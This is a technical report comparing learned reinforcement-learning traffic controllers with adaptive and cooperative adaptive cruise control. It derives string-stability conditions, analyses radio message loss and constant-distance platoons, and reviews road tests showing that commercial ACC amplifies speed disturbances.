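# Running learned driving controllers on individual cars: a comparison with cooperative adaptive cruise control and the requirements of real traffic

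## What are these controllers for, and what does "decentralised" mean?

A traffic-smoothing controller is software that sets a car's speed and following distance to improve the flow of the surrounding traffic as well as the occupants' own journey. Two research traditions have produced such controllers. Control engineers start from adaptive cruise control (ACC), which uses the car's own sensors to hold a set speed or a set gap to the car ahead. They add data sent by radio from the cars ahead to create cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC). Machine-learning researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program finds a driving rule by trial and error in simulated traffic. This report calls a car with either kind of controller an automated vehicle (AV), although a human driver usually supervises from behind the wheel.

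These controllers have two uses. The first is to damp stop-and-go waves, which are bands of slow traffic that travel backwards along a road, often with no visible cause. The second is to prevent a drop in flow at bottlenecks such as lane closures and busy on-ramps. When more cars arrive than a bottleneck can pass, traffic breaks down and the outflow drops, typically by around 20 per cent according to *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing). *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues, 2020) proposes using autonomous vehicles as moving traffic lights that hold back the inflow enough to prevent this drop.

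### How a wave forms and grows

Ordinary drivers can produce a jam on a road with no obstacle. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, put 22 cars on a flat circular track 230 m round and asked the drivers to cruise at about 30 km/h while following the car ahead safely. The cars started almost evenly spaced and at first flowed freely. Then small differences in the gaps appeared and grew until several cars had to stop briefly. After three minutes, five cars were in a jam while the others drove at about 40 km/h. The jam moved backwards round the track at roughly 20 km/h, which is also the speed of jams on real motorways.

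A jam moves upstream while keeping its size when cars pull away from the front as others arrive at the back. A jam can start when one driver slows slightly. The driver behind notices a moment later, after the gap has shrunk, and brakes somewhat harder to restore it. The next driver faces a sharper slowdown and does the same. On a lightly used road the gaps are long enough to absorb these slowdowns, but above a critical density they are too short, and any small fluctuation can become a jam.

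Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, looked for that density on a larger ring, 314 m in circumference, in an indoor baseball stadium. They varied the number of cars from 10 to 40. Traffic stayed free with 25 or fewer cars and jams appeared from 28 upwards, which puts the threshold between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre. The 2008 ring, at 0.096, had been just above it. Traffic on real expressways breaks down at about 0.025 cars per metre, but it moves three times as fast and needs about three times the spacing, so the figures agree fairly well. On the first day the drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not fluctuate more as density increased. The researchers left out that day's main sessions, but the discarded data suggest that a density which normally produces waves need not do so if people follow differently.

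### A formula for the human driver

To train or test a controller in simulation, researchers need a model of everyone else on the road. The usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber and colleagues designed to reproduce the congestion they had measured on German motorways. In the form that Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, used, a driver's acceleration is

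$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\,\bigl[\,1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^{2}\,\bigr],\qquad s^*=s_0+\max\left(0,\;vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $s$ is the bumper-to-bumper gap and $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, which is positive when the driver is catching up. The first two terms in the square bracket describe driving on an empty road, where the car accelerates at up to $a$ and eases off as it approaches the desired speed $v_0$. The exponent $\delta$ sets how late it eases off. The last term slows the car, and it grows as $s$ falls towards and below the desired gap $s^*$. This desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, a time gap $T$ multiplied by speed, and an extra allowance when the car ahead is slower. The parameter $b$ is a comfortable braking rate.

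If every car drives at the same steady speed, the acceleration is zero and the formula gives the equilibrium gap:

$$s_e=\frac{s_0+vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}}}.$$

Jang and colleagues trained their controllers for Interstate 24, the motorway near Nashville, Tennessee, where 100 automated cars drove in rush-hour traffic in November 2022. Their simulated human drivers had $v_0=35$ m/s, $T=1.24$ s, $a=1.3$ m/s², $b=2.0$ m/s², $\delta=4$ and $s_0=2$ m. At 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, the numerator is $2+12.4=14.4$ m. The square root is very nearly 1 at such a low speed, so the equilibrium gap is about 14.4 m.

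### String stability

Such traffic is string stable if a speed disturbance, or wave, does not grow as it passes back from car to car. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, distinguish this from local stability. A single follower is locally stable if it returns to its proper gap behind a leader driving at constant speed. Every car in a line can meet this easier condition, and a tap on the brakes can still grow into a standstill further back.

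The test for string stability works on small departures from equilibrium, for which any car-following formula reduces to three numbers. Let $f_s$ be the change in acceleration for each extra metre of gap, $f_v$ the change for each extra metre per second of the car's own speed, and $f_l$ the change for each extra metre per second of the leader's speed. Local stability requires $f_s>0$ and $f_v<0$. String stability requires in addition

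$$f_v^2-f_l^2\;\ge\;2f_s.$$

Roughly, a car that corrects its gap strongly needs enough damping of its speed to match, or it overshoots and hands a larger disturbance to the car behind. For the IDM at equilibrium, differentiation gives

$$f_s=\frac{2a\,s^{*2}}{s_e^{3}},\qquad f_l=\frac{2a\,s^*}{s_e^{2}}\cdot\frac{v}{2\sqrt{ab}},\qquad f_v=-\frac{a\,\delta\,v^{\delta-1}}{v_0^{\delta}}-\frac{2a\,s^*}{s_e^{2}}\left(T+\frac{v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right).$$

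With the Interstate 24 parameters at 10 m/s, $f_s\approx0.179$, $f_l\approx0.556$ and $f_v\approx-0.782$. These signs meet the conditions for local stability. But the left side of the string test is about 0.30 and the right side is about 0.36, so the parameters fail the test and disturbances grow. Jang and colleagues intended this, because the controllers would have had nothing to learn if waves in the simulation died out unaided.

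How fast do they grow? Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, use an equivalent test that answers this, by comparing the size of the follower's speed swing with the leader's at every frequency $\omega$. In the symbols above, the ratio is

$$|\Gamma(\omega)|=\sqrt{\frac{f_s^2+\omega^2f_l^2}{(f_s-\omega^2)^2+\omega^2f_v^2}},$$

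and string stability means that it never exceeds 1. In the worked example it exceeds 1 only for oscillations that take longer than about 27 seconds. Quicker ones fade. Gunter and colleagues found likewise that a line of string-unstable cars can still damp some disturbances. The worst case is an oscillation of about 40 seconds, which gains roughly 1 per cent at each car. That sounds harmless, but it amounts to a quarter after 24 cars and to more than a doubling after 100.

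A longer time gap would fix the problem but reduce the lane's capacity. If the simulated drivers kept $T$ at about 2.1 s and changed nothing else, they would just pass the test at 10 m/s. Their gaps would then be about 23 m, and for cars 5 m long the lane would carry nearly a third fewer vehicles per hour at that speed. CACC avoids much of this loss by sending the leader's acceleration by radio, so the follower can respond before the gap has changed.

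### From cruise control to mixed autonomy

Most ACC systems keep a constant time gap, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by one's own speed. Human drivers tend to keep a gap of 1 to 2 seconds, and the international standard for ACC allows 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. Engineers had shown by the mid-1990s that keeping a constant distance at all speeds lacks basic stability properties when the car has only its own sensors. A constant time gap makes string stability possible but does not guarantee it. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude from their review that the ACC systems now on sale are not string stable, because manufacturers have favoured a comfortable ride, which makes the systems respond slowly.

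For decades to come, any such system will share the road with human drivers. In *Flow*, Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) call this condition mixed autonomy, meaning any mix of automated and human-driven cars. The penetration rate is the share of vehicles that carry the controller. At a low rate, the controller's goal matters a great deal. A string-stable car only avoids making the wave worse, whereas a traffic-smoothing car must also offset the growth caused by the human drivers behind it. In one of Jang and colleagues' evaluation set-ups, each AV led 24 simulated human drivers, a penetration rate of 4 per cent. On the figures above, those 24 drivers enlarge a 40-second oscillation by about a quarter, so the AV must shrink it by about a fifth to cancel the growth. In simulation, the learned controllers smoothed traffic by opening larger gaps than the IDM drivers did and using the extra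 room to absorb the slowdown.

Wu and colleagues also see a difference in aim. ACC and CACC serve the car or the few adjacent cars that carry them, while their own learned controllers targeted the average speed of all vehicles on the road.

### Learning a driving rule

Reinforcement learning needs a simulator and a reward. At each time step, the controller receives an observation, which is whatever data it has, and returns an action. The simulator then simulates all the cars for one time step and returns the reward, a number that records how well that step went. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and it is now usually a neural network. Training runs the simulation many times and adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less.

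One of the two controllers that Jang and colleagues developed is a convenient example, although the other was the one used on the road. Its observation includes the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Its action is an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². The reward falls with the fuel that the AV and the cars behind it burn, with harsh acceleration, and with gaps that are too small or too large. Large gaps are penalised because, without some such limit, the controller could save the most fuel by stopping and staying stopped.

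Almost every traffic problem of this kind is partially observable, because the observation leaves out much of the state of the road. A radar that measures the car ahead cannot directly detect a wave half a kilometre further on. Past observations can help a controller infer what is missing, and Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, warns that a policy which uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one with a memory. Memory is not always needed, though. Wu and colleagues got close to the best achievable average speed on a simulated version of Sugiyama's ring using a small neural network with no memory.

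### Three senses of "decentralised"

Papers in this field often describe a controller as centralised or decentralised without specifying in what sense. Either term can refer to how the policy was trained, where its observations come from, or where its actions are chosen. A design can be centralised in one of these respects and decentralised in another, and most of the confusion about putting learned controllers on real cars comes from not distinguishing the three.

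Training is centralised if the learning algorithm uses data that no single car would have on the road. A common method uses a critic, a second network that estimates how well things will turn out and helps to correct the policy during training. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), car $i$ draws its action $a_i$ from a policy $\pi_i(\cdot\mid o_i)$ that depends only on its own observation $o_i$, while the critic $Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ may take in the full state $s$ and the actions of all $N$ cars. After training, the car runs the policy without the critic. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes centralised training with local execution as the dominant arrangement in current work. Amato points out that nobody has defined this arrangement formally, and he applies the label to any method that uses information in training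 that the agents will lack later.

Observation is local if the car relies on its own sensors and central if it needs data about the whole road. Radio messages from neighbouring cars fall in between. The choice of action is central if one program computes the commands for all the AVs and local if each car computes its own.

Amato's discussion of the fully observable case suggests that the last of these is not the only one that matters. If every car received the complete state of the road, each could run a copy of the central program and carry out only its own part of the answer. Each car would then choose its actions locally but still depend on the same flow of data as a central controller. Removing that data makes the problem much harder. The time needed to find the best policy grows polynomially with the size of the problem when every car has a full view, but essentially doubly exponentially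 in the worst case when each has only its own local view.

Control can be decentralised even when every car runs the same software. Wu and colleagues distinguish a single control law that commands several vehicles from one that each vehicle runs for itself. The second arrangement is parameter sharing, in which every car runs the same trained network on its own observations and gets its own output.

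Four designs recur in the rest of the subject, and they differ as follows.

| Design | Training | Observation | Choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program for all cars | Central | Central: data from all AVs | Central |
| Local policies trained jointly | Central, with many AVs in one simulation | Local: the car's own sensors | Local |
| Local policies guided by a server | In simulation, with one AV at a time | Mixed: own sensors plus target speeds from the server | Local |
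| CACC | None in the usual form; engineers choose the formula | Own sensors plus radio from cars ahead | Local |

The bottleneck controllers of Vinitsky and colleagues belong in the second row, at least in the version that uses only local sensing. Between 20 and 200 simulated AVs learned together, with the flow out of the bottleneck as their common measure of success. Training was central in the weaker sense that all the AVs shared one network, which learned from their pooled experience. There was no critic with a view of every car. The researchers also tried adding data on the wider traffic to the observations, which made observation partly central but left action local.

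The Interstate 24 controllers belong in the third row. Each car worked out its own settings without communicating with the others, so the controllers were decentralised in their actions. Their observations were not decentralised, because they included target speeds from the Speed Planner, a program on a central server that used traffic data from further down the road.

*Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, a paper on definitions and operating concepts, distinguishes vehicle-to-vehicle CACC, in which cars exchange data directly, from infrastructure-to-vehicle CACC, in which roadside equipment supplies guidance such as a target speed. The Interstate 24 cars are more like the infrastructure-to-vehicle variant than the sensor-only policies for the bottleneck, both in what they receive and in where they compute. They differ from that variant in their driving rule, which was learned in a simulator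 rather than written as a formula by an engineer.

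## How does cooperative adaptive cruise control work without a central controller?

In vehicle-to-vehicle CACC, each car runs the same short formula on its own processor, and the only outside input it needs is a radio message from the car ahead. The example below uses the design by Ploeg, Scheepers and colleagues in *Design and experimental evaluation of cooperative adaptive cruise control*, which is meant to let cars drive at short time gaps without speed disturbances growing as they pass to the cars behind.

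### The control law

Number the cars from the front, so that car $i$ follows car $i-1$. Car $i$ has speed $v_i$ and acceleration $a_i$, and the gap in front of it is $d_i$. With a constant time gap $T$ and a standstill distance $d_0$, the gap error is

$$e_i=d_i-d_0-T\,v_i,$$

which is positive when the car has dropped too far back. Radar measures the gap and the closing speed, and the car knows its own speed and acceleration, so it can work out both $e_i$ and its rate of change $\dot e_i$ unaided. As Acciani, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic String Stability of Vehicle Platoons via Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, point out, it has no simple way to measure how hard the car ahead is accelerating relative to itself. The radio supplies that missing quantity.

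The controller's output is a desired acceleration $u_i$, which goes to the engine and brakes. They do not deliver it at once. In the usual model,

$$\tau\,\dot a_i+a_i=u_i(t-\varphi),$$

nothing happens for a dead time $\varphi$, and then the acceleration approaches the desired value with a lag $\tau$. The control law is

$$T\,\dot u_i+u_i=k_p\,e_i+k_d\,\dot e_i+u_{i-1}(t-\theta).$$

The terms in $k_p$ and $k_d$ are feedback and make the car accelerate when it is too far back or falling further back, and brake when it is too close or getting closer. A controller with only these terms would be an ordinary ACC. The last term, the feedforward, is the desired acceleration of the car ahead, which arrives by radio $\theta$ seconds late.

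The left-hand side smooths the response over roughly $T$ seconds. When the car ahead speeds up, the follower should end at the same speed with a longer gap, and this smoothing lets the gap lengthen exactly as fast as the spacing rule requires. If messages arrived instantly and the two cars were identical, the gap error would stay at zero, and the feedback would only have to correct for wind, hills and measurement errors.

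The message contains the acceleration that the leader's controller has commanded. The follower receives this command before the leader's engine has acted on it, so the two cars begin to respond at almost the same time.

### From one car to the next

The size of a disturbance after it passes one car follows from a few lines of algebra. The Laplace transform replaces differentiation by multiplication by a variable $s$ and a delay of $\theta$ seconds by the factor $D=e^{-\theta s}$. Setting $s=j\omega$, where $j$ is the square root of −1, gives the response to an oscillation of frequency $\omega$. Let $q_i$ be the position of car $i$, leaving out constants such as car lengths, and let

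$$G=\frac{e^{-\varphi s}}{s^2(\tau s+1)},\qquad K=k_p+k_d s.$$

The vehicle model becomes $q_i=G\,u_i$, the gap error becomes $e_i=q_{i-1}-(1+Ts)\,q_i$, and the control law becomes $(1+Ts)\,u_i=K e_i+D\,u_{i-1}$. Multiply the control law by $G$. If the cars are identical, $G\,u_{i-1}$ is simply $q_{i-1}$, so

$$(1+Ts)\,q_i=GK\bigl[q_{i-1}-(1+Ts)\,q_i\bigr]+D\,q_{i-1}.$$

Collecting terms gives the ratio of one car's motion to that of the car ahead:

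$$\Gamma_{\text{CACC}}=\frac{1}{1+Ts}\cdot\frac{D+GK}{1+GK},\qquad \Gamma_{\text{ACC}}=\frac{1}{1+Ts}\cdot\frac{GK}{1+GK}.$$

The second formula is the first without the radio term. String stability still requires $|\Gamma|\le1$ at every frequency. Ploeg, van de Wouw and Nijmeijer (2014), in *Lp String Stability of Cascaded Systems*, treat this attenuation of disturbances along the line as an essential requirement for any system with short gaps. Acciani and colleagues state it in terms of signal energy, where the sum of one car's squared commands over time must be less than that of the car ahead.

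With an ideal radio link, $\theta=0$ and $D=1$. The second fraction in $\Gamma_{\text{CACC}}$ then cancels, and what remains is

$$|\Gamma_{\text{CACC}}|=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\omega^2T^2}},$$

which is below 1 at every frequency for any positive $T$, however small. The feedback gains, the lag and the dead time have all dropped out.

Without the radio they do not. For slow oscillations, the ACC formula gives approximately

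$$|\Gamma_{\text{ACC}}|^2\approx1+\omega^2\left(\frac{2}{k_p}-T^2\right),$$

so string stability requires at least $T\ge\sqrt{2/k_p}$. An ACC car responds only after an error has appeared, and it then has to make up the lost ground by overshooting. A long time gap hides the overshoot.

### The shortest stable gap

Acciani and colleagues list typical values for a car of $\tau=0.1$ s, $\varphi=0.2$ s and $\theta=0.02$ s. With these values and gentle feedback gains of $k_p=0.2$ and $k_d=0.7$, the worst case for ACC is slow oscillations, and the shortest string-stable time gap is $\sqrt{2/0.2}=3.16$ s, which is longer than the international standard for ACC allows. For CACC, the worst case is an oscillation with a period of about 12 seconds, and the shortest gap is 0.25 s.

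The same formulas show how much depends on what information the follower receives and how late it arrives. The distances in the last column are for 25 m/s (90 km/h) and exclude the standstill distance.

| What the follower knows of the leader's acceleration | Shortest string-stable time gap | Distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded value, no delay | Any above zero | Any above zero |
| Commanded value, 0.02 s late | 0.25 s | 6 m |
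| Commanded value, 0.1 s late | 0.57 s | 14 m |
| Actual value, no delay | 1.0 s | 25 m |
| Nothing | 3.16 s | 79 m |

The minimum gap grows roughly with the square root of the message delay, so a fivefold increase in delay slightly more than doubles it. The row for the actual acceleration shows the effect of actuator delay. The leader's acceleration lags its command by 0.3 s of dead time and lag, and the follower's engine then takes another 0.3 s to respond. Sending the command instead of the actual acceleration avoids the leader's share of this delay.

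The ACC figure depends heavily on the gains. With $k_p=1$ and $k_d=1.5$, the minimum falls to 1.4 s, which the standard allows, but the car then responds five times as strongly to each metre of gap error, including errors that are only radar noise. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute instability in commercial ACC to its slow, comfortable response, which corresponds to a small $k_p$.

Other researchers have looked for a minimum time gap that depends less on one choice of gains. Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, collect several such results for a car that receives data only from the car directly ahead. In one, the minimum is the largest actuator lag in the line, and in another it is $\tau+\theta$ when the lag exceeds the message delay. In a third, it is $2(\tau+\theta)/(2k_a+1)$, where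 $k_a$ is the weight on the acceleration of the car ahead. With the values above and $k_a=1$, these minimums are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08 s. None of the formulas includes the dead time $\varphi$, so a real car will need a larger gap.

Massow and colleagues add a thought experiment that gives the shortest possible gap. Suppose the follower copies the leader's commands exactly, $\theta$ seconds late. It then passes every point on the road $\theta$ seconds after the leader and at the same speed, so disturbances neither grow nor shrink. The gap is the distance travelled in that time, which is half a metre at 25 m/s with $\theta=0.02$ s. No car could safely drive that close, but the calculation shows that communication over a good link is not the main obstacle to short gaps.

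### Which cars a vehicle receives data from

The derivation used messages from only the car directly ahead, which is the most common arrangement. *String-stable CACC design and experimental validation, a frequency-domain approach* also uses a wireless link with only the nearest preceding vehicle. This arrangement is appealing because a car needs no information about the rest of the line, including whether there is one.

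In a platoon, a line of cars that drive as a group, data from further ahead arrive before a disturbance travels back through the line, so a car can respond sooner. *Controller synthesis for string stability of vehicle platoons* presents a method for including the string-stability requirement directly in the design specifications and applies it to controllers that use data from one or two cars ahead. In the two-car scheme in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2019), each car receives the position, speed and acceleration of the two cars in front of it. In *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Razzaghpour, Shahram and colleagues, 2021), each car receives data from all the cars ahead of it, including the platoon leader.

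Razzaghpour and colleagues simulated 15 cars whose leader slowed from 20 to 15 m/s and then sped up to 25 m/s. With ACC, the whole line took about 15 seconds to adapt to the slowdown and 20 seconds to adapt to the acceleration. When each car received data from all the cars ahead, the line adapted to each change in about 10 seconds or less. In ACC, each car must wait for the one in front to change speed, so the delays add up along the line.

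Using direct contact with the leader to get this speed makes a platoon harder to organise. The platoon can be no longer than the radio's range, which Razzaghpour and colleagues estimate at 15 to 25 cars for a range of 300 m. The cars must also agree on who the leader is and in what order they are driving. Massow and colleagues rejected leader data for their own design partly because a car would have to identify vehicles it cannot see. A message from the car directly ahead is easier to check, because a camera or radar can confirm that the sender is where it should be. Massow and colleagues also expect messages from a distant leader to go missing more often when other cars in between are transmitting.

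The more cars a vehicle needs data from, the less local its observation is, although it still chooses its own actions.

### When messages go missing

Radio links fail most often in congestion, which the controllers are meant to reduce. Under the dedicated short-range standard that Wang and colleagues describe, cars compete for turns to transmit on a shared channel. If a car has not won a turn by the time its next message is ready, it drops the old one. Two senders too far apart to detect each other can also transmit at once and spoil both messages. Both failures become more likely as more cars come within range.

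One way for a CACC car to handle a lost message is to assume that the sender's speed has not changed since its last message. Razzaghpour and colleagues tested this in simulated platoons of 5 to 25 cars that exchanged ten messages a second, removing up to 60 per cent of the messages at random. Some platoons kept a time gap of 0.8 s and others a fixed distance of 15 m. With 25 cars and the highest loss, the difference between the fastest and slowest car averaged 0.26 m/s with the time gap and 0.67 m/s with the fixed distance. Both still did better than ACC. The fixed-distance platoons did worse than the time-gap platoons because fixed spacing itself depends more on the data. Shorter gaps were not the cause, since a gap of 0.8 s is only 8 to 16 m at the simulated speeds of 10 to 20 m/s.

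Acciani and colleagues built the losses into the control law. Their controller switches between two formulas, one that uses the received command and one for moments when no message has come. Suppose each message goes missing with probability $p$. If the design calls for a weight $\bar L$ on the leader's command, the controller uses

$$L=\frac{\bar L}{1-p}$$

whenever a message does arrive, so that the average weight is still $\bar L$. When half the messages fail, the car responds twice as strongly to those it gets. On average it then behaves as if the link were perfect. An average can hide violent swings, so the remaining freedom in the gains goes to making the actual motion vary as little as possible around it. Acciani and colleagues considered demanding that nearly every possible sequence of losses produce a stable line, but judged that this would require too long a time gap. In simulation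 their controller coped with high rates of loss.

Both studies assumed that message losses are independent of one another. At ten messages a second and 60 per cent independent loss, a car still gets a new message every quarter of a second on average, and the chance of losing ten given messages in a row is less than 1 per cent. Crowding on a radio channel lasts longer than the tenth of a second between messages, so real losses probably come in runs, which are harder for the controller to handle.

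In a longer outage, the car can estimate the leader's acceleration from its own radar. As the table shows, even a perfect and instantaneous estimate of the actual acceleration requires a time gap of 1.0 s. A real estimate requires more because it has to filter noise out of successive radar readings. If the estimate is also poor, the car is left with plain ACC, which requires 3.16 s with the gentle gains. A car that has been following at 0.25 s and 25 m/s must therefore open its gap by about 19 m to reach even 1.0 s. At 2 m/s slower than its leader, this takes more than nine seconds, and every car behind has to slow down as well. Frequent switching between modes would create the disturbances that CACC is supposed to remove.

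Wang and colleagues tried to prevent message losses instead. In their scheme, some cars in the platoon temporarily stop transmitting so that the others' messages get through. For each period, a program goes through every pattern of silent and transmitting cars, calculates how likely each link is to fail at the current traffic density, and picks the pattern with the smallest expected speed oscillations. The front car always transmits. In simulations based on recorded traffic, this damped oscillations better than any fixed pattern. Choosing a pattern for 15 cars takes just under a minute, and traffic is assumed to stay roughly the same during that time. The platoon also needs traffic density data from roadside equipment, and its cars have to agree on a pattern, so the scheme loses some of the decentralisation that made CACC attractive.

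On a road where only some cars have CACC, the most common cause of a missing message will be that the car ahead has no transmitter. If 4 per cent of cars have CACC and they are scattered at random, only one in 25 of them follows another directly. The other CACC cars run as ACC.

### Keeping a constant distance

A time gap covers more distance as speed rises. According to Giordano, Segata and colleagues, commercial ACC keeps a gap of at least 36 m at 130 km/h, while some CACC designs hold a constant distance, such as 5 m, at any speed.

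If the cars keep a constant distance, $T=0$ and the low-frequency formula gives $|\Gamma_{\text{ACC}}|^2\approx1+2\omega^2/k_p$, which exceeds 1 whatever the gain. According to Farnam and Sarlette (2018), in *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller*, no linear controller can achieve string stability from the relative distances to any fixed number of cars ahead.

With an ideal radio link and $T=0$, $|\Gamma_{\text{CACC}}|$ is exactly 1, so disturbances pass down the line unchanged. Any message delay raises its peak above 1. For the example car with a delay of 0.02 s, the worst oscillation grows by 1.7 per cent at each car, or about 40 per cent over 20 cars. Designers can use data from the platoon leader to restore string stability, or accept the growth and keep the platoon short.

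Massow and colleagues published a design in October 2026 that keeps the gap between cars short in queues at overloaded traffic lights. If all the cars in a queue set off together and keep the spacing they had at standstill, more of them clear the junction on each green. The benefit depends on most cars having the system, so the researchers designed it for older petrol, diesel and hybrid cars. It reuses the car's own radar, sensors and engine interface, and adds a radio and a new control unit.

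The controller uses model predictive control. Twenty times a second, it computes the best sequence of commands for the near future and carries out the first. Each car sends its speed, actual acceleration and commanded acceleration to the car behind. When the leader starts moving, its follower receives the data slightly late and must briefly accelerate harder than the leader to close the extra gap. The next car must accelerate harder still. Each car also sends its position in the line, and its follower adds one to get its own, so no central program needs to assign positions. To stop the required acceleration from growing too large, a car whose position exceeds a set limit switches to a time gap and so begins a new platoon.

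Massow and colleagues compared strict constant distance with two looser versions, one that lets the gap stretch elastically while the car accelerates and one that adds a tiny time gap of 0.05 s. In a simulated line of 30 identical cars, the strictest version raised the peak commanded acceleration by 3.6 per cent at each car, the elastic version raised it by 0.7 per cent, and the version with the time gap did not raise it at all. But the time gap also made the line stretch more, with the gaps growing by a total of up to 17.5 m beyond standstill spacing, compared with 2.3 m for the strictest version.

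A diesel Mercedes then followed a hybrid one on the former airfield of Berlin's Tegel airport, with a nominal gap of 2.95 m and a target speed of 30 km/h. The strictest version held the gap to within 20 cm as the cars set off. The follower's peak acceleration exceeded the leader's by 7.6 per cent with the strictest version, 5.1 per cent with the elastic one and 3.1 per cent with the one that used a tiny time gap. If each further car added the same percentage and passengers tolerated up to 3.3 m/s², a leader setting off at 2 m/s² could head a platoon of 7 cars with the strictest version, 11 with the elastic one and 17 with the tiny time gap.

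Those platoon lengths are extrapolated from a single follower, and they also depend on the leader. When a petrol Mercedes that accelerated more abruptly led, the increases rose to between 10 and 16 per cent, and the strictest version went from worst to best. The same calculation would then limit platoons to four to six cars.

Stable spacing does not guarantee that the cars can stop in time. The simulated cars did not collide in an emergency stop, but they all had equally good brakes. If the follower's brakes are 10 per cent weaker than the leader's, the follower needs about 1.3 m more to stop from 50 km/h, which is nearly half of the 2.95 m gap. Any delay in responding adds to that distance. Massow and colleagues did not test full braking. Their hardest stop was at 4 m/s², with a larger gap.

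### What the proofs assume

The cancellation that makes CACC work with any time gap relies on identical cars. If the cars differ, the radio term $D$ becomes $D\,G_i/G_{i-1}$, and the difference between the two drivetrains has the same effect as a change in message delay. If the leader in the worked example has 0.1 s less dead time than the follower, the shortest stable gap rises from 0.25 to 0.62 s. Differences of this size are common. In the Tegel tests, the petrol car's dead time and engine lag totalled 0.3 s and the diesel's 0.4 s.

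The designer must also know those lags and delays. Massow and colleagues simulated a start in which the controller's figures for its own car were wrong, varying the lag, dead time and strength of response within a range they considered realistic for existing cars. With the strictest version, the largest gap error grew from 6 cm to about 1 m. With the looser versions, it grew to about 50 cm. The errors died away afterwards in every case, which the researchers present as evidence of robustness at the points they tested, not as a proof of stability.

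Finally, a transfer function exists only for a linear system, one in which doubling the command doubles the response and braking mirrors acceleration. Gear changes and the limits of engines and brakes break this assumption, and so do electric cars. In *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles*, Faghihian, Ansari Bonab and Sargolzaei (2026) measured a Ford Mustang Mach-E in 25 acceleration and 40 deceleration trials and found that they needed separate constants for driving and regenerative braking. Because their model switches between the two, they could not use the frequency test. They proved that their controller's gap error settles, still assuming identical cars, and checked string stability by comparing the speeds of successive cars over a standard drive cycle. This comparison can show that a disturbance did not grow on that cycle,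 whereas the frequency test covers every possible disturbance, but only for linear cars.

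## What have road tests of ordinary and cooperative cruise control shown?

Carmakers keep the formulas in their ACC systems secret, so outsiders have to judge string stability from how the cars drive. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) did this in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* for seven 2018 models from two manufacturers, all widely available in the United States. The models ranged from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV, and one was a hybrid.

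### Ordinary ACC

In most of the tests, a lead car drove at set speeds while one test car followed with its ACC on. The lead car alternated between 55 and 49 mph (about 88 and 79 km/h), then made larger swings, slow steps and brief dips of up to 20 mph. Satellite receivers recorded the speeds and gaps over more than 1,200 miles of driving. For each car, the researchers then looked for the constants that made this formula best reproduce its speed:

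$$\frac{dv}{dt}=k_1\,[\,s(t-\tau)-\eta-T\,v\,]+k_2\,[\,v_l(t-\tau)-v\,].$$

Here $s$ is the gap, $v_l$ the leader's speed, $T$ the time gap, $\eta$ the gap at standstill and $\tau$ a sensing delay. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the car responds to errors in the gap and to differences in speed. The researchers fitted them to part of the data and checked the result against the rest.

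All seven cars came out string unstable, at both their shortest and their longest gap settings. The fitted constants also show how far they were from stability. If one leaves out the delay, which only makes matters worse, the string test from the first section becomes

$$k_1T^2+2k_2T\ge2.$$

None of the fourteen combinations of car and setting scores above 0.9. One of them, a full-size sedan at its shortest setting, had $k_1=0.052$, $k_2=0.338$ and $T=0.82$ s, which gives 0.59. With those gains, it would need a time gap of about 2.5 s to pass, or at least 3.5 s once the fitted delay of 0.95 s is included. The longest setting on that car was about 2 s, so a driver could not select a large enough gap.

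Gunter and colleagues then put seven of these sedans in a line behind a computer-controlled lead car, all at the shortest following setting and at 50 mph. When the lead car slowed by 6 mph, each follower braked harder than the one in front. The last one slowed by 25 mph, which took it below the minimum speed for its ACC and returned control to the driver. The drop in speed grew by an average of about 23 per cent at each car. In their worst case, the simulated human drivers used to train the Interstate 24 controllers add about 1 per cent at each car, although that figure is for a lower speed and a different kind of disturbance.

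The researchers ran this direct test only on the sedan. For the other six models, the conclusion depends on the fitted formula, which was generally least accurate for sudden dips in speed. Its largest error in predicting the gap came in the sudden-dip test of the hybrid, which braked well but accelerated modestly. In the one case where the researchers could compare the formula with a real line of cars, it underestimated the slowdown, predicting that the last sedan would slow only to about 33 mph. In simulated lines of the other models, the disturbance grew at very different rates. With one SUV at its shortest gap setting, an ACC dropped out in any line of more than four vehicles, whereas the hybrid kept going in lines of up to 15. A longer gap setting slowed the growth for almost every model.

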